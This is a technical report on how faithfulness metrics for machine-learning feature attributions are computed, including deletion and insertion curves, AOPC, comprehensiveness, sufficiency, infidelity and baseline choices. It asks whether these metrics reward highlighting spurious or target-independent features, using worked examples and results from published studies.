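# Faithfulness metrics for explanations, and whether they reward attribution to spurious or target-independent features

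## Feature attributions and what it means for one to be faithful

A feature attribution assigns a number to each part of a machine learning model's input, indicating how important that part was to a particular prediction. Engineers and researchers compute attributions because most models in use, especially neural networks, have too many parameters for anyone to work out the reasons for a prediction by reading them. When the input is an image, the numbers form a saliency map, which is brightest at the pixels that mattered most. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution accurately describes how the model behaves, and faithfulness metrics are numerical scores designed to measure it.

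In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow (or a light background at the bottom of the picture) and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's appearance. It therefore classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Their attribution method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an image, and it highlighted the snow in the husky photograph. Of 27 graduate students who looked at ten of the predictions, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow or background as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25.

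We can be sure that map was right only because the classifier was deliberately set up to rely on the snow. With an ordinary classifier, the students would have had no way to check the map, and they would probably have found one that highlighted the dog's ears and muzzle more sensible.

### Models, targets and scores

A model here is a function f that takes an input x, consisting of d numbers called features, and returns an output. The features of a photograph are its pixels or patches of neighbouring pixels, and those of a hospital record are entries such as age and blood pressure. The target is the real-world quantity or label that the developers trained the model to predict, such as the species of the animal or whether the patient is ill. The output differs from the target whenever the model makes a mistake, as when it returns "wolf" for the husky in the snow, whose target is "husky".

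A classifier computes a number, called the class score, for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. The score may be a probability or a logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. An attribution explains one class score, usually that of the label the model picked. Evaluators then hold that label fixed, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) specifies. If the attribution explains the "wolf" score, they keep tracking that score even after altering the picture so much that the model would answer "husky".

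There are dozens of ways to compute an attribution, and four come up repeatedly in this report. The gradient method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, which is how fast the score would change if that feature changed very slightly. Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how far the score falls. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adds features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages that change over every possible order. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's total change.

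These quantities can differ even for a very simple function. Let the score be min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and let zero stand for an absent feature. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because a slight change in the larger number does not affect the score. Integrated gradients gives the same answer. Occlusion gives 1 to both features, since setting either to zero lowers the score to zero. Averaging over the orders in which features are added gives ½ to each, because the score rises only when the second feature is added, and each feature comes second in half the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out the results for integrated gradients and averaging over orders, thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one over the other.

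Attribution methods disagree substantially on real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey concludes that no attribution is free of assumptions. Anyone who wants to use one therefore needs a reason to choose it over the others.

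### Faithful, plausible, and right for a purpose

How good an explanation looks is a poor basis for judging whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

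An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would look like a poor explanation and lead them to distrust the wrong answers. The highlights would still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

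*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the top. A saliency map that depends on what the model has learned should change greatly under this test. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the attribution values were scrambled by then. A plain edge detector, which uses no model, produced similar images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that Guided Backpropagation passes a version of the test built on purpose-made tasks. That makes the case against the method less certain, but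 judging maps by eye is still unreliable.

A perfectly faithful explanation can still mislead someone who uses it to answer a question that isn't about the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a medical condition that causes a symptom. A model may predict the condition from the symptom, and an attribution that highlights the symptom is then faithful to the model. But a doctor who took it as a hint about treatment would be mistaken, because suppressing the symptom changes the model's output without changing the condition. Which errors are acceptable also depends on the purpose. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, contrast a loan applicant, who needs every listed feature to affect the decision, with a scientist looking for protein interactions, who can rule out false leads but doesn't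 want to miss a true one.

### Why the tests intervene

Saliency maps for real models cannot be graded against the correct map, because nobody has it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot supply it either, since if they understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Some evaluators have used boxes that people drew around the object and measured how much of the attribution fell inside. This compares the map with what the model should have used, so grading with a box around the husky would have given a low score to the one map known to be right.

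A heat map marks some parts of the input as mattering more than others to the prediction. An evaluator can test this by changing the input and running the model again, for example by erasing the parts that supposedly matter and checking whether the class score drops. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a definition, under which an attribution is faithful if its numbers predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance.

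The same definition also requires the model's training to have covered inputs altered in that way. A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out resembles nothing in an ordinary training set, and Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2017 that the score might fall simply because the network was not trained on such images. They reported that no empirical test they could think of would distinguish between artefacts of the alteration, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they used axioms instead. Many others kept using such tests, and Haufe and colleagues describe faithfulness metrics as widely accepted stand-ins for correctness.

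A heat map can also be read in two ways. It may mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted features, or that those features are enough to produce it, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness does not settle which. The two readings can easily conflict. If a picture has two patches of snow and either is enough for the model to predict "wolf", erasing one patch leaves the score unchanged, and so does keeping only that patch. A test that erases features would therefore mark the patch as unimportant and a test that restores them would mark it as decisive, without either test measuring incorrectly.

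### Reliance and association

All of these interventions test whether the model's output changes with a feature, but not whether the feature is related to the target. The argument over faithfulness metrics depends on this distinction. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) draws a similar one between explaining a fitted model and explaining the process that generated the data.

Here, a model relies on a feature if changing that feature's value in the input, while leaving the other values alone, changes the output for at least some inputs. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) uses a graded version for whole datasets, "model reliance", which compares the model's error before and after shuffling the feature's values among the examples. A feature is associated with the target if knowing its value alone changes the target's probability distribution in the data at hand. This means the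 feature and the target are statistically dependent, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) adopt as a necessary condition for calling a feature important in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*.

| | Associated with the target | Not associated with the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on it** | Ordinary informative feature (blood pressure, for a disease that raises it); spurious correlate (snow behind the wolves) | Suppressor (age, in the example below) |
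| **Model does not rely on it** | Informative feature the model ignores (the animal's own appearance, for the snow classifier) | Neither (the serial number of a patient's file) |

Snow is in the same cell as blood pressure. It perfectly predicted the species in the 20 training photographs, but it is spurious because that link may not hold in the next batch. Testing the model alone cannot determine whether it will.

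The top right cell is strange because it is not obvious why a good model would rely on a feature unrelated to its target. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with blood pressure and age. Imagine a disease that is associated with raised blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, and we can suppose it is 120 at thirty and 140 at seventy. A reading of 140 is then 20 points too high for the younger patient but normal for the older one. A model has to subtract the effect of age to use the reading properly, so it needs age as an input, even though age alone does not help predict who is ill. Age is a suppressor here, a feature that improves the prediction by letting the model cancel noise in another feature.

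Whether such a model "uses" age depends on what one changes. If someone edits the age in the record and leaves the blood pressure as it was, the model's score changes. If the patient actually grows older, blood pressure rises too, and in the ideal case the two effects cancel and the score does not change. The definition of reliance above uses the first kind of change because most faithfulness metrics do.

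A saliency map does not show whether a highlighted feature is, for example, a spurious correlate or a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, varied how a translucent watermark related to the label and examined the effect on the maps. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, the watermark lay on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, making it a spurious correlate. In the second, it lay on half of each, so it carried no information about the label and could at most act as a suppressor. The third had no watermark. Networks trained on the first version exploited the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate the two classes (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs.

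On watermarked test pictures, five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, whichever version of the training data the network had seen. The presence of the watermark in the test picture accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in that figure, while whether training had made the watermark informative accounted for 2 to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the attribution maps mostly highlight whatever is visually salient, largely independently of the model. That may go a little too far, because networks trained without the watermark did slightly worse when it appeared in balanced test data (0.87 against 0.90). The watermark evidently affected their outputs, and a faithful map should show some of that effect.

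Faithfulness metrics can be compared by which cells they reward an explanation for highlighting, and whether they should. There is little dispute that an explanation should highlight blood pressure and not the serial number. It should also highlight snow, since a user looking for flaws in the classifier wants to see it. The disagreement is over age. Haufe and colleagues hold that an attribution fit for the usual purposes must not highlight it, a requirement they call the statistical association property, while anyone who wants a description of the model will expect it to be highlighted.

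## How deletion, insertion and related scores are computed

Most faithfulness metrics come down to one procedure, which needs only a model, an input and an attribution:

1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top feature, or the top few, with a baseline such as zero.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record the class score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the features that remain, leaving the earlier replacements in place.
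5. Plot the recorded scores against the share of features replaced, and take the area under the curve.

The deletion test sets features to their baseline values one after another, starting from the top of the ranking, and measures the area under the curve of the model's score. If the top-ranked features are the ones the model depends on, the score falls early and the area is small. The insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise early and gives a large area.

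Because the replacements accumulate, both tests can pick up effects that occlusion misses. For example, covering only an eye or only the mouth in an image of a face may hardly change the score, while covering both may change it a great deal (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022, *Making Sense of Dependence*).

### From flipped pixels to deletion and insertion

An early version of the procedure, by Bach and colleagues, worked on images whose pixels had only two possible values. They flipped the pixels one at a time, in order of attribution. Colour photographs have no opposite value to flip to, so Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and overwrote them with random values, most relevant square first. Write Dₖ for the input after k replacements, so that D₀ is the original.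 Their score for one image is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(D₀) − f(Dₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

The area over the perturbation curve is the average drop in the class score as squares of the image are replaced with random values, starting with the most relevant, so a larger value is better. "Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned" stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because only the order of the highly relevant regions mattered for its comparison. It repeated the random filling ten times and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three datasets.

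Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, had the largest area on all three datasets. Bach, who had proposed LRP, was also an author of the comparison, though Samek and colleagues argue that the test does not artificially favour the method. On one set of scene photographs, gradient maps did worse than a random ranking. Samek and colleagues suggest that the classifier, which was trained on a different collection, had poorly shaped gradients for these images.

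Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced deletion and insertion in the form that most later work uses, along with an attribution method of their own. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, give compact formulas. With N features, and Iₖ for the input that keeps only the top k and has the baseline everywhere else:

deletion area = 1/N · Σ f(Dₖ), summed over k = 1, …, N

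insertion area = 1/N · Σ f(Iₖ), summed over k = 1, …, N

Petsiuk and colleagues used different baselines for the two tests. For deletion they set pixels to zero. For insertion they started from a blurred copy of the image, because an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas might look to the classifier like a balloon. Their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were as follows for two image classifiers:

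| Attribution method | ResNet50 deletion ↓ | ResNet50 insertion ↑ | VGG16 deletion ↓ | VGG16 insertion ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window (occlusion) | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE did best in every column. Insertion areas are larger, and so better, for ResNet50, but all four deletion areas are smaller, and so better, for VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless describe the values as better for ResNet50, which they find intuitive because it is the better classifier. A likely reason for the split is that ResNet50 gives higher probabilities throughout, which would enlarge both areas. If so, part of each score reflects the model's confidence rather than the saliency map.

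### A worked example

Let f = 3a + 2b + c, with a = b = c = 1 and a baseline of zero. Deleting a, then b, then c lowers the score from 6 to 3, then 1, then 0. Each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of (4.5 + 2 + 0.5)/3 = 2.33. Dividing by the full score of 6 normalises the area to 0.39.

| Order | Deletion scores | Deletion area | Insertion scores | Insertion area |
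|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0.39 | 0, 3, 5, 6 | 0.61 |
| b, a, c | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0.44 | 0, 2, 5, 6 | 0.56 |
| c, b, a | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 0.61 | 0, 1, 3, 6 | 0.39 |

Reversing the order swaps the deletion and insertion areas. The deletion area averages 0.5 over all six orders, so 0.5 is the expected score for a random ranking. The perfect ranking gets 0.39 and the worst gets 0.61, so a reader who assumes a scale from 0 to 1 could easily mistake 0.39 for a mediocre score.

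The two areas in each row add up to 1 because this function is a plain sum, so each feature's contribution is the same no matter when it is removed. The areas need not add up to 1 when features interact. For example, the classifier from the previous section predicts "wolf" if either of two patches of snow is present. If it scores 1 for "wolf" and 0 otherwise, deleting the patches one at a time gives 1, 1, 0 and inserting them gives 0, 1, 1, whichever patch comes first. Both areas are 0.75, which is poor for deletion and good for insertion, and ranking the patches differently would change neither.

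The definition of the area also varies. The formula from Schinagl and colleagues averages the scores after each replacement and leaves out the starting score. For the order a, b, c, it gives (3 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.22 after normalisation, whereas the straight-line method gave 0.39. The gap is the same for every order, so it does not affect which attribution scores best, and it shrinks as the steps become smaller. But it is another reason not to compare numbers across papers, which often use one name for different quantities, as Subhash and colleagues found in their survey.

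### Choices the evaluator has to make

**What to record.** Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability of the predicted class. This requires no labels, so the target plays no part in the result. *TimeREISE* (2022), which explains time series classifiers, computes the areas from classification accuracy instead. Accuracy depends on the target, but it is coarser. Suppose the model in the worked example outputs "yes" whenever f exceeds 2. Deleting in the order a, b, c then gives yes, yes, no, no, and so does b, a, c, so accuracy can't distinguish these two rankings, although the class score can.

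Other tasks need different scores. An object detector returns boxes around objects, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) measures how similar the detector's output on the partly covered image is to the original detection. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) records the probability that a language model's answer flips. With this score, a large deletion area and a small insertion area are good, the reverse of the usual reading.

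**Step size.** A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so replacing them one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the model. Replacing more pixels at each step saves time but loses information, because the order of features within a step doesn't affect the score. If the first step in the worked example removed two features, the orders a, b, c and b, a, c would both give 6, 1, 0.

An evaluator can also delete the least important features first, and then the score should stay high for as long as possible. If this test and the insertion test use the same baseline, one is the other run backwards, since deleting the bottom two of three features leaves the same input as inserting the top one. In the example, deleting c, b, a gives scores of 6, 5, 3, 0, and inserting a, b, c gives 0, 3, 5, 6. The two tests give separate evidence only if their baselines differ, as they do in RISE.

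Some evaluators report the insertion area minus the deletion area. The correct ranking in the example then scores 0.22, the reversed one −0.22, and a random one 0 on average. A single number is convenient for a leaderboard, but it can hide disagreement between the two tests. The snow classifier also scores 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, although its insertion result is favorable and its deletion result is unfavorable.

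### Only the ranking counts

The evaluator uses the attribution values only in step 1 and then works from a list of positions. Schinagl and colleagues note that both areas depend only on the relative order of the values. In the worked example, the attributions (3, 2, 1), (300, 2, 1) and (0.03, 0.02, 0.01) all give a deletion area of 0.39. A reader of the second set would conclude that a matters 150 times as much as b, when it matters 1.5 times as much.

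Ranking also requires a decision about how to treat negative attributions, which mark features that count against the class. Let f = 3a + b − 2c, again with every feature at 1, so the score is 2. Ranking by signed value gives the order a, b, c and scores of 2, −1, −2, 0, while ranking by absolute size gives a, c, b and scores of 2, −1, 1, 0. The signed order has the smaller area, even though it puts c last and c has twice the effect of b. A method that reports only absolute sizes is therefore at a disadvantage in the deletion test. The gradient maps in the comparison by Samek and colleagues had no signs, because combining the derivatives for each pixel's colour channels removed them.

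### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the most common metrics are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, adapted them from earlier work for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Both metrics score a selected set R of tokens (words or pieces of words). With m for the probability of the predicted class:

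comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without R)

sufficiency = m(full text) − m(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the tokens lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when low, because a low value means that the tokens alone were enough to support the prediction. Either value can be negative if removing text makes the model more confident.

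Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend heavily on how much R contains. In the worked example, using f in place of a probability, selecting only a gives a comprehensiveness of 3 and a sufficiency of 3. Selecting a and b gives 5 and 1, which are both better, even though the ranking is the same. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix R at the top k tokens, where k is the average length of the passages people marked in that dataset. To avoid relying on a single cut-off, they also average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. This amounts to a coarse deletion curve with most of its points near the top of the ranking.

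Random rankings served as a baseline. On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. On articles about clinical trials, the model's attention weights agreed with the human markings far better than LIME or gradients did (0.506 against 0.014 and 0.016, on a scale where 1 is perfect). Yet the comprehensiveness of the attention weights was −0.002, about the same as random. This fits the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, but it is weak evidence because the model was poor at this task and no method's comprehensiveness exceeded 0.05.

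### Scores that depend on the model

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define both text metrics by averaging over every step:

AOPC = 1/N · Σ [f(x) − f(Dₖ)], summed over k = 1, …, N

Comprehensiveness is this quantity when features are ranked from most to least important, and sufficiency is the same quantity with the ranking reversed. In this form, comprehensiveness equals f(x) minus the deletion area, so the text and image metrics are more closely related than their names suggest.

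The formula has a flaw that matters when comparing two models. Edin and colleagues built four functions of four features, each of which outputs 1 when all the features are 1, and calculated the best scores any ranking could get.

| Model | Best comprehensiveness ↑ | Best sufficiency ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ or x₄) | 0.60 | 0.325 |
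| 0.7 (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ and x₄) | 0.925 | 0.65 |

The correct attributions for the two weighted sums are known exactly, but they get different scores because one function spreads its reliance over more features. With "or", the first deletion doesn't change the output because the partner feature is enough to maintain it, while with "and", the first deletion lowers the output by 0.7. Comparing raw scores would mistake these differences between functions for differences between explanations.

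Their remedy is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For the model 3a + 2b + c, the AOPC is 4.67 for the best order and 3.33 for the worst. The order a, c, b gets 4.33, which normalises to 0.75. Finding the best and worst scores exactly means searching all N! orders, or 3.6 million for ten features. Edin and colleagues therefore also offer an approximation called beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each step. It takes about B × N² runs of the model. Setting B to 5 was enough on most of their datasets, but one set of news articles required a B of 1,000.

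Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five datasets. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest attainable AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores changed how the models ranked, and on the news articles the rank correlation between their raw and normalised comprehensiveness was only 0.25. The ranking of attribution methods within a single model changed little, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Raw scores are therefore usable for choosing an attribution method for one model, but they are unreliable evidence that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare models in this way.

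Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model violates assumptions shared by most attribution methods, such as that features act independently, but they did not test this.

### Infidelity, which tests the sizes

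Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that does use the attribution values. The evaluator draws a random perturbation p, a list of amounts to subtract from the features. The attribution φ then serves as a forecast: multiplying each feature's attribution by the amount subtracted, and adding up, predicts how far the score will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast:

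infidelity = average over p of [p·φ − (f(x) − f(x − p))]²

Suppose p removes one of the three features in the worked example, each with equal probability. The attribution (3, 2, 1) matches every drop and has an infidelity of 0. The attribution (30, 20, 10) has the same order and the same deletion area, but its errors are 27, 18 and 9, so its infidelity is 378. An older measure by Ancona and colleagues is stricter than deletion area but less strict than infidelity. It correlates the summed attributions of a deleted subset with the resulting drop, so it penalises wrong proportions but not attributions that are all too large by the same factor.

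The result depends on which perturbations the evaluator draws. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of p:

- For a vanishingly small change to one feature, the best attribution is the gradient.
- For setting one feature at a time to zero, it is occlusion.
- For setting random subsets to zero, with particular probabilities, it is the average over orders that SHAP uses.
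- For setting everything to the baseline at once, it is any attribution that adds up to the total change, which includes integrated gradients.

(For all but the gradient, this holds once the attribution is multiplied by the change in each feature.) These methods gave different attributions for min(x₁, x₂) in the previous section, and infidelity cannot settle which is right, because the choice of p determines which method scores best. It can measure how well an attribution predicts a kind of change that someone has an independent reason to care about.

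An infidelity of zero isn't always attainable either. In the example with two patches of snow, suppose p erases the left patch, the right patch or both, with equal probability. Erasing one patch doesn't change the score, so each attribution should be 0. But erasing both lowers the score by 1, so the attributions should add up to 1. The best compromise is ⅓ for each patch, which gives an infidelity of 1/9. As with AOPC, a raw value is hard to interpret without knowing the best attainable one. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

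### Language models and the amount of text retained

Decoder-only language models, such as Llama and Mistral, produce text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. An attribution for such a model scores the input tokens separately for each output token. Deleting whole words can leave text unlike anything in the training data, so in 2024 Zhao and Shan introduced softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, called Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Huang and Chan found that these versions reward attributions for the amount of text they retain.

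In the soft versions each token needs an attribution sᵢ between 0 and 1, which serves as a probability. For sufficiency, the evaluator keeps each token with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) to zero. For comprehensiveness, the evaluator keeps it with probability 1 − sᵢ. The effect is the Hellinger distance H between the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With H₀ for the distance when every embedding is zero:

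Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H) / H₀

Soft-NC = H / H₀

Giving every token an attribution of 1 explains nothing, but it scores well on both tests. The sufficiency test keeps the whole text, so H is 0 and Soft-NS is 1, its maximum. The comprehensiveness test removes the whole text, so H equals H₀ and Soft-NC is also 1.

Real attributions differ in the same way, though less drastically. On film reviews with Llama, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. Random attributions scored 0.132 on Soft-NS, more than any of the six, which scored between 0.032 and 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan propose in the same paper, scored higher, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

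Their correction compares all methods at the same expected share of retained tokens, π. The evaluator raises every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average of sᵢ^α equals π. For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three tokens on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and keep 1.6. Repeating the test for π from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it is the final score. The power preserves the order of the tokens but changes their proportions. In this example, the ratio of the largest attribution to the smallest falls from about 20 to 4.5. The corrected metrics therefore don't test the exact sizes that the attribution method reported.

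The correction worked as intended on sufficiency, where random attributions fell to last place on average for both main models (seven and eight billion parameters) and no method clearly dominated. Grad-ELLM came first on comprehensiveness for both models, but its lead on one was only 0.520 to 0.517. Its lead on the other, 0.919 to 0.887, came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions on which every method scored above 1.5, while no score on the other four datasets exceeded 0.82. (Values above 1 occur when the altered text shifts the output further than empty text does.) Averaged over those four datasets, Grad-ELLM scored 0.55, behind two older methods at 0.57.

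For each model and dataset, Huang and Chan also chose how many of the network's layers Grad-ELLM combines, keeping the setting that scored best on these same metrics. This tuning alone could explain a narrow lead. When they held the model's attention fixed at its original values, so that removing a word could not redirect attention to other words, no method was clearly best on comprehensiveness.

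Even after the correction, random attributions outscored some of the older methods on comprehensiveness. They beat three of the eight real methods in the set of results with the larger lead, and three of seven on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The methods generally outscored random attributions only when π was above about one half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the attributions ranked the wrong words highest.

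## How the replacement for a deleted feature changes the score

The deletion test would not need a baseline if a model could run without the deleted feature. Most models cannot, because the function f takes d numbers and has no output for d − 1 of them. Convolutional networks such as ResNet50 slide small filters across the whole picture, and Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that this leaves no way to cut a hole for the network to ignore. The evaluator has to put something there, and several replacements are in common use:

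| Baseline | What goes in place of the deleted pixels |
|---|---|
| Constant | Black, white, or the average or median colour of the dataset |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same region |
| Noise | Random values, either instead of the pixels or added to them |
| Training-set patch | The same region of some other training image |
| Inpainting | A guess at the content, based on the surrounding pixels |
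| Attention masking | Nothing, because the model skips the region |

Attention masking works only with transformers. These models split an image into patches (or a text into tokens) and combine them through a mechanism called attention, which can leave out chosen patches or tokens. Some models built from decision trees can also skip a feature.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) distinguishes two ways to replace deleted features. A conditional baseline draws values that are plausible given the rest of the input. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, their average over many such draws is the probability of the class given the remaining features. A marginal baseline ignores the rest of the input when drawing values. If the lower half of a picture of a husky in the snow is deleted, a conditional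 baseline would mostly fill in more snow, while a marginal one might fill in a carpet.

### Lost evidence and strange inputs

When deleting pixels lowers the class score, the pixels may have held evidence for the class. Or the score may have fallen only because the altered image is unlike the training images (out of distribution), as Sundararajan and colleagues warned.

Jain and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded what ResNet-50 predicted. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the original label. With half of each image black, the predictions were concentrated in a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which are reasonable labels for a grid of black squares. One photograph of a flatworm got a wrong label whether the missing patches were the most important, the least important or a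 random selection.

This effect can reward a map for highlighting a region that contains no evidence. Adding a patch of empty sky to the earlier model 3a + 2b + c, with every feature at 1, leaves the score at 6 because the sky contributes nothing. But suppose that a black square in the sky makes the picture look like a puzzle and lowers the score by 4, to a minimum of zero.

| Order of deletion | Scores | Deletion area |
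|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, sky | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.29 |
| sky, a, b, c | 6, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.21 |

The map that ranks the sky first gets the better score. This can happen even when the sky doesn't help the model at all, not even indirectly as a suppressor does.

Covering the sky does change the output, so one could argue that the map is accurate. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept part of this argument. They write that, for a single trained model, the score unambiguously fell because replacing the features changed the output. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and a model's response to inputs unlike those in its training data largely reflects other things.

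Hase and colleagues give the example of a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To delete a word, the evaluator replaces it with a mask token. Every deletion produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data for this task. The model's output for that input, and therefore the measured importance of every word, depends on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, and they apply the same criticism to metrics.

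Jain and colleagues found that when they replaced deleted patches with black, their test could not distinguish ResNet-50's own LIME maps from random ones. They also tested LIME maps from a copy of the network trained from a different random seed and from a vision transformer, both of which should do worse than ResNet-50's own. They blacked out the patches each map ranked highest and counted how often ResNet-50's prediction changed. The rate was about the same for all four sets of maps. When they ran the test on the vision transformer, dropping patches outright, the transformer's own maps clearly did best and the random ones had little effect. ResNet-50's own maps also came first after they retrained it on images with half the patches blacked out. LIME itself deletes patches to compute its maps, so the black replacement may have damaged the original maps as well as the test. Because random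 maps did as well as the others, the original test cannot show which was at fault.

### Different baselines favour different methods

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the choice of baseline matters even for a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. Compare a zero baseline with one that subtracts random noise, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 and so ½ on average. Deleting feature i lowers the expected score by:

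zero baseline: wᵢxᵢ − wᵢ·0 = wᵢxᵢ

noise baseline: wᵢxᵢ − wᵢ(xᵢ − ½) = ½wᵢ

In a linear model these drops add up, so deleting the features with the largest drops first gives the smallest deletion area. Under the zero baseline, the best ranking is by wᵢxᵢ, the gradient times the input. Integrated gradients (starting from zero), occlusion and RISE produce this ranking for a linear model. Under the noise baseline, the best ranking is by wᵢ, the plain gradient. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, also gives this ranking. The same methods score best on the insertion test under each baseline.

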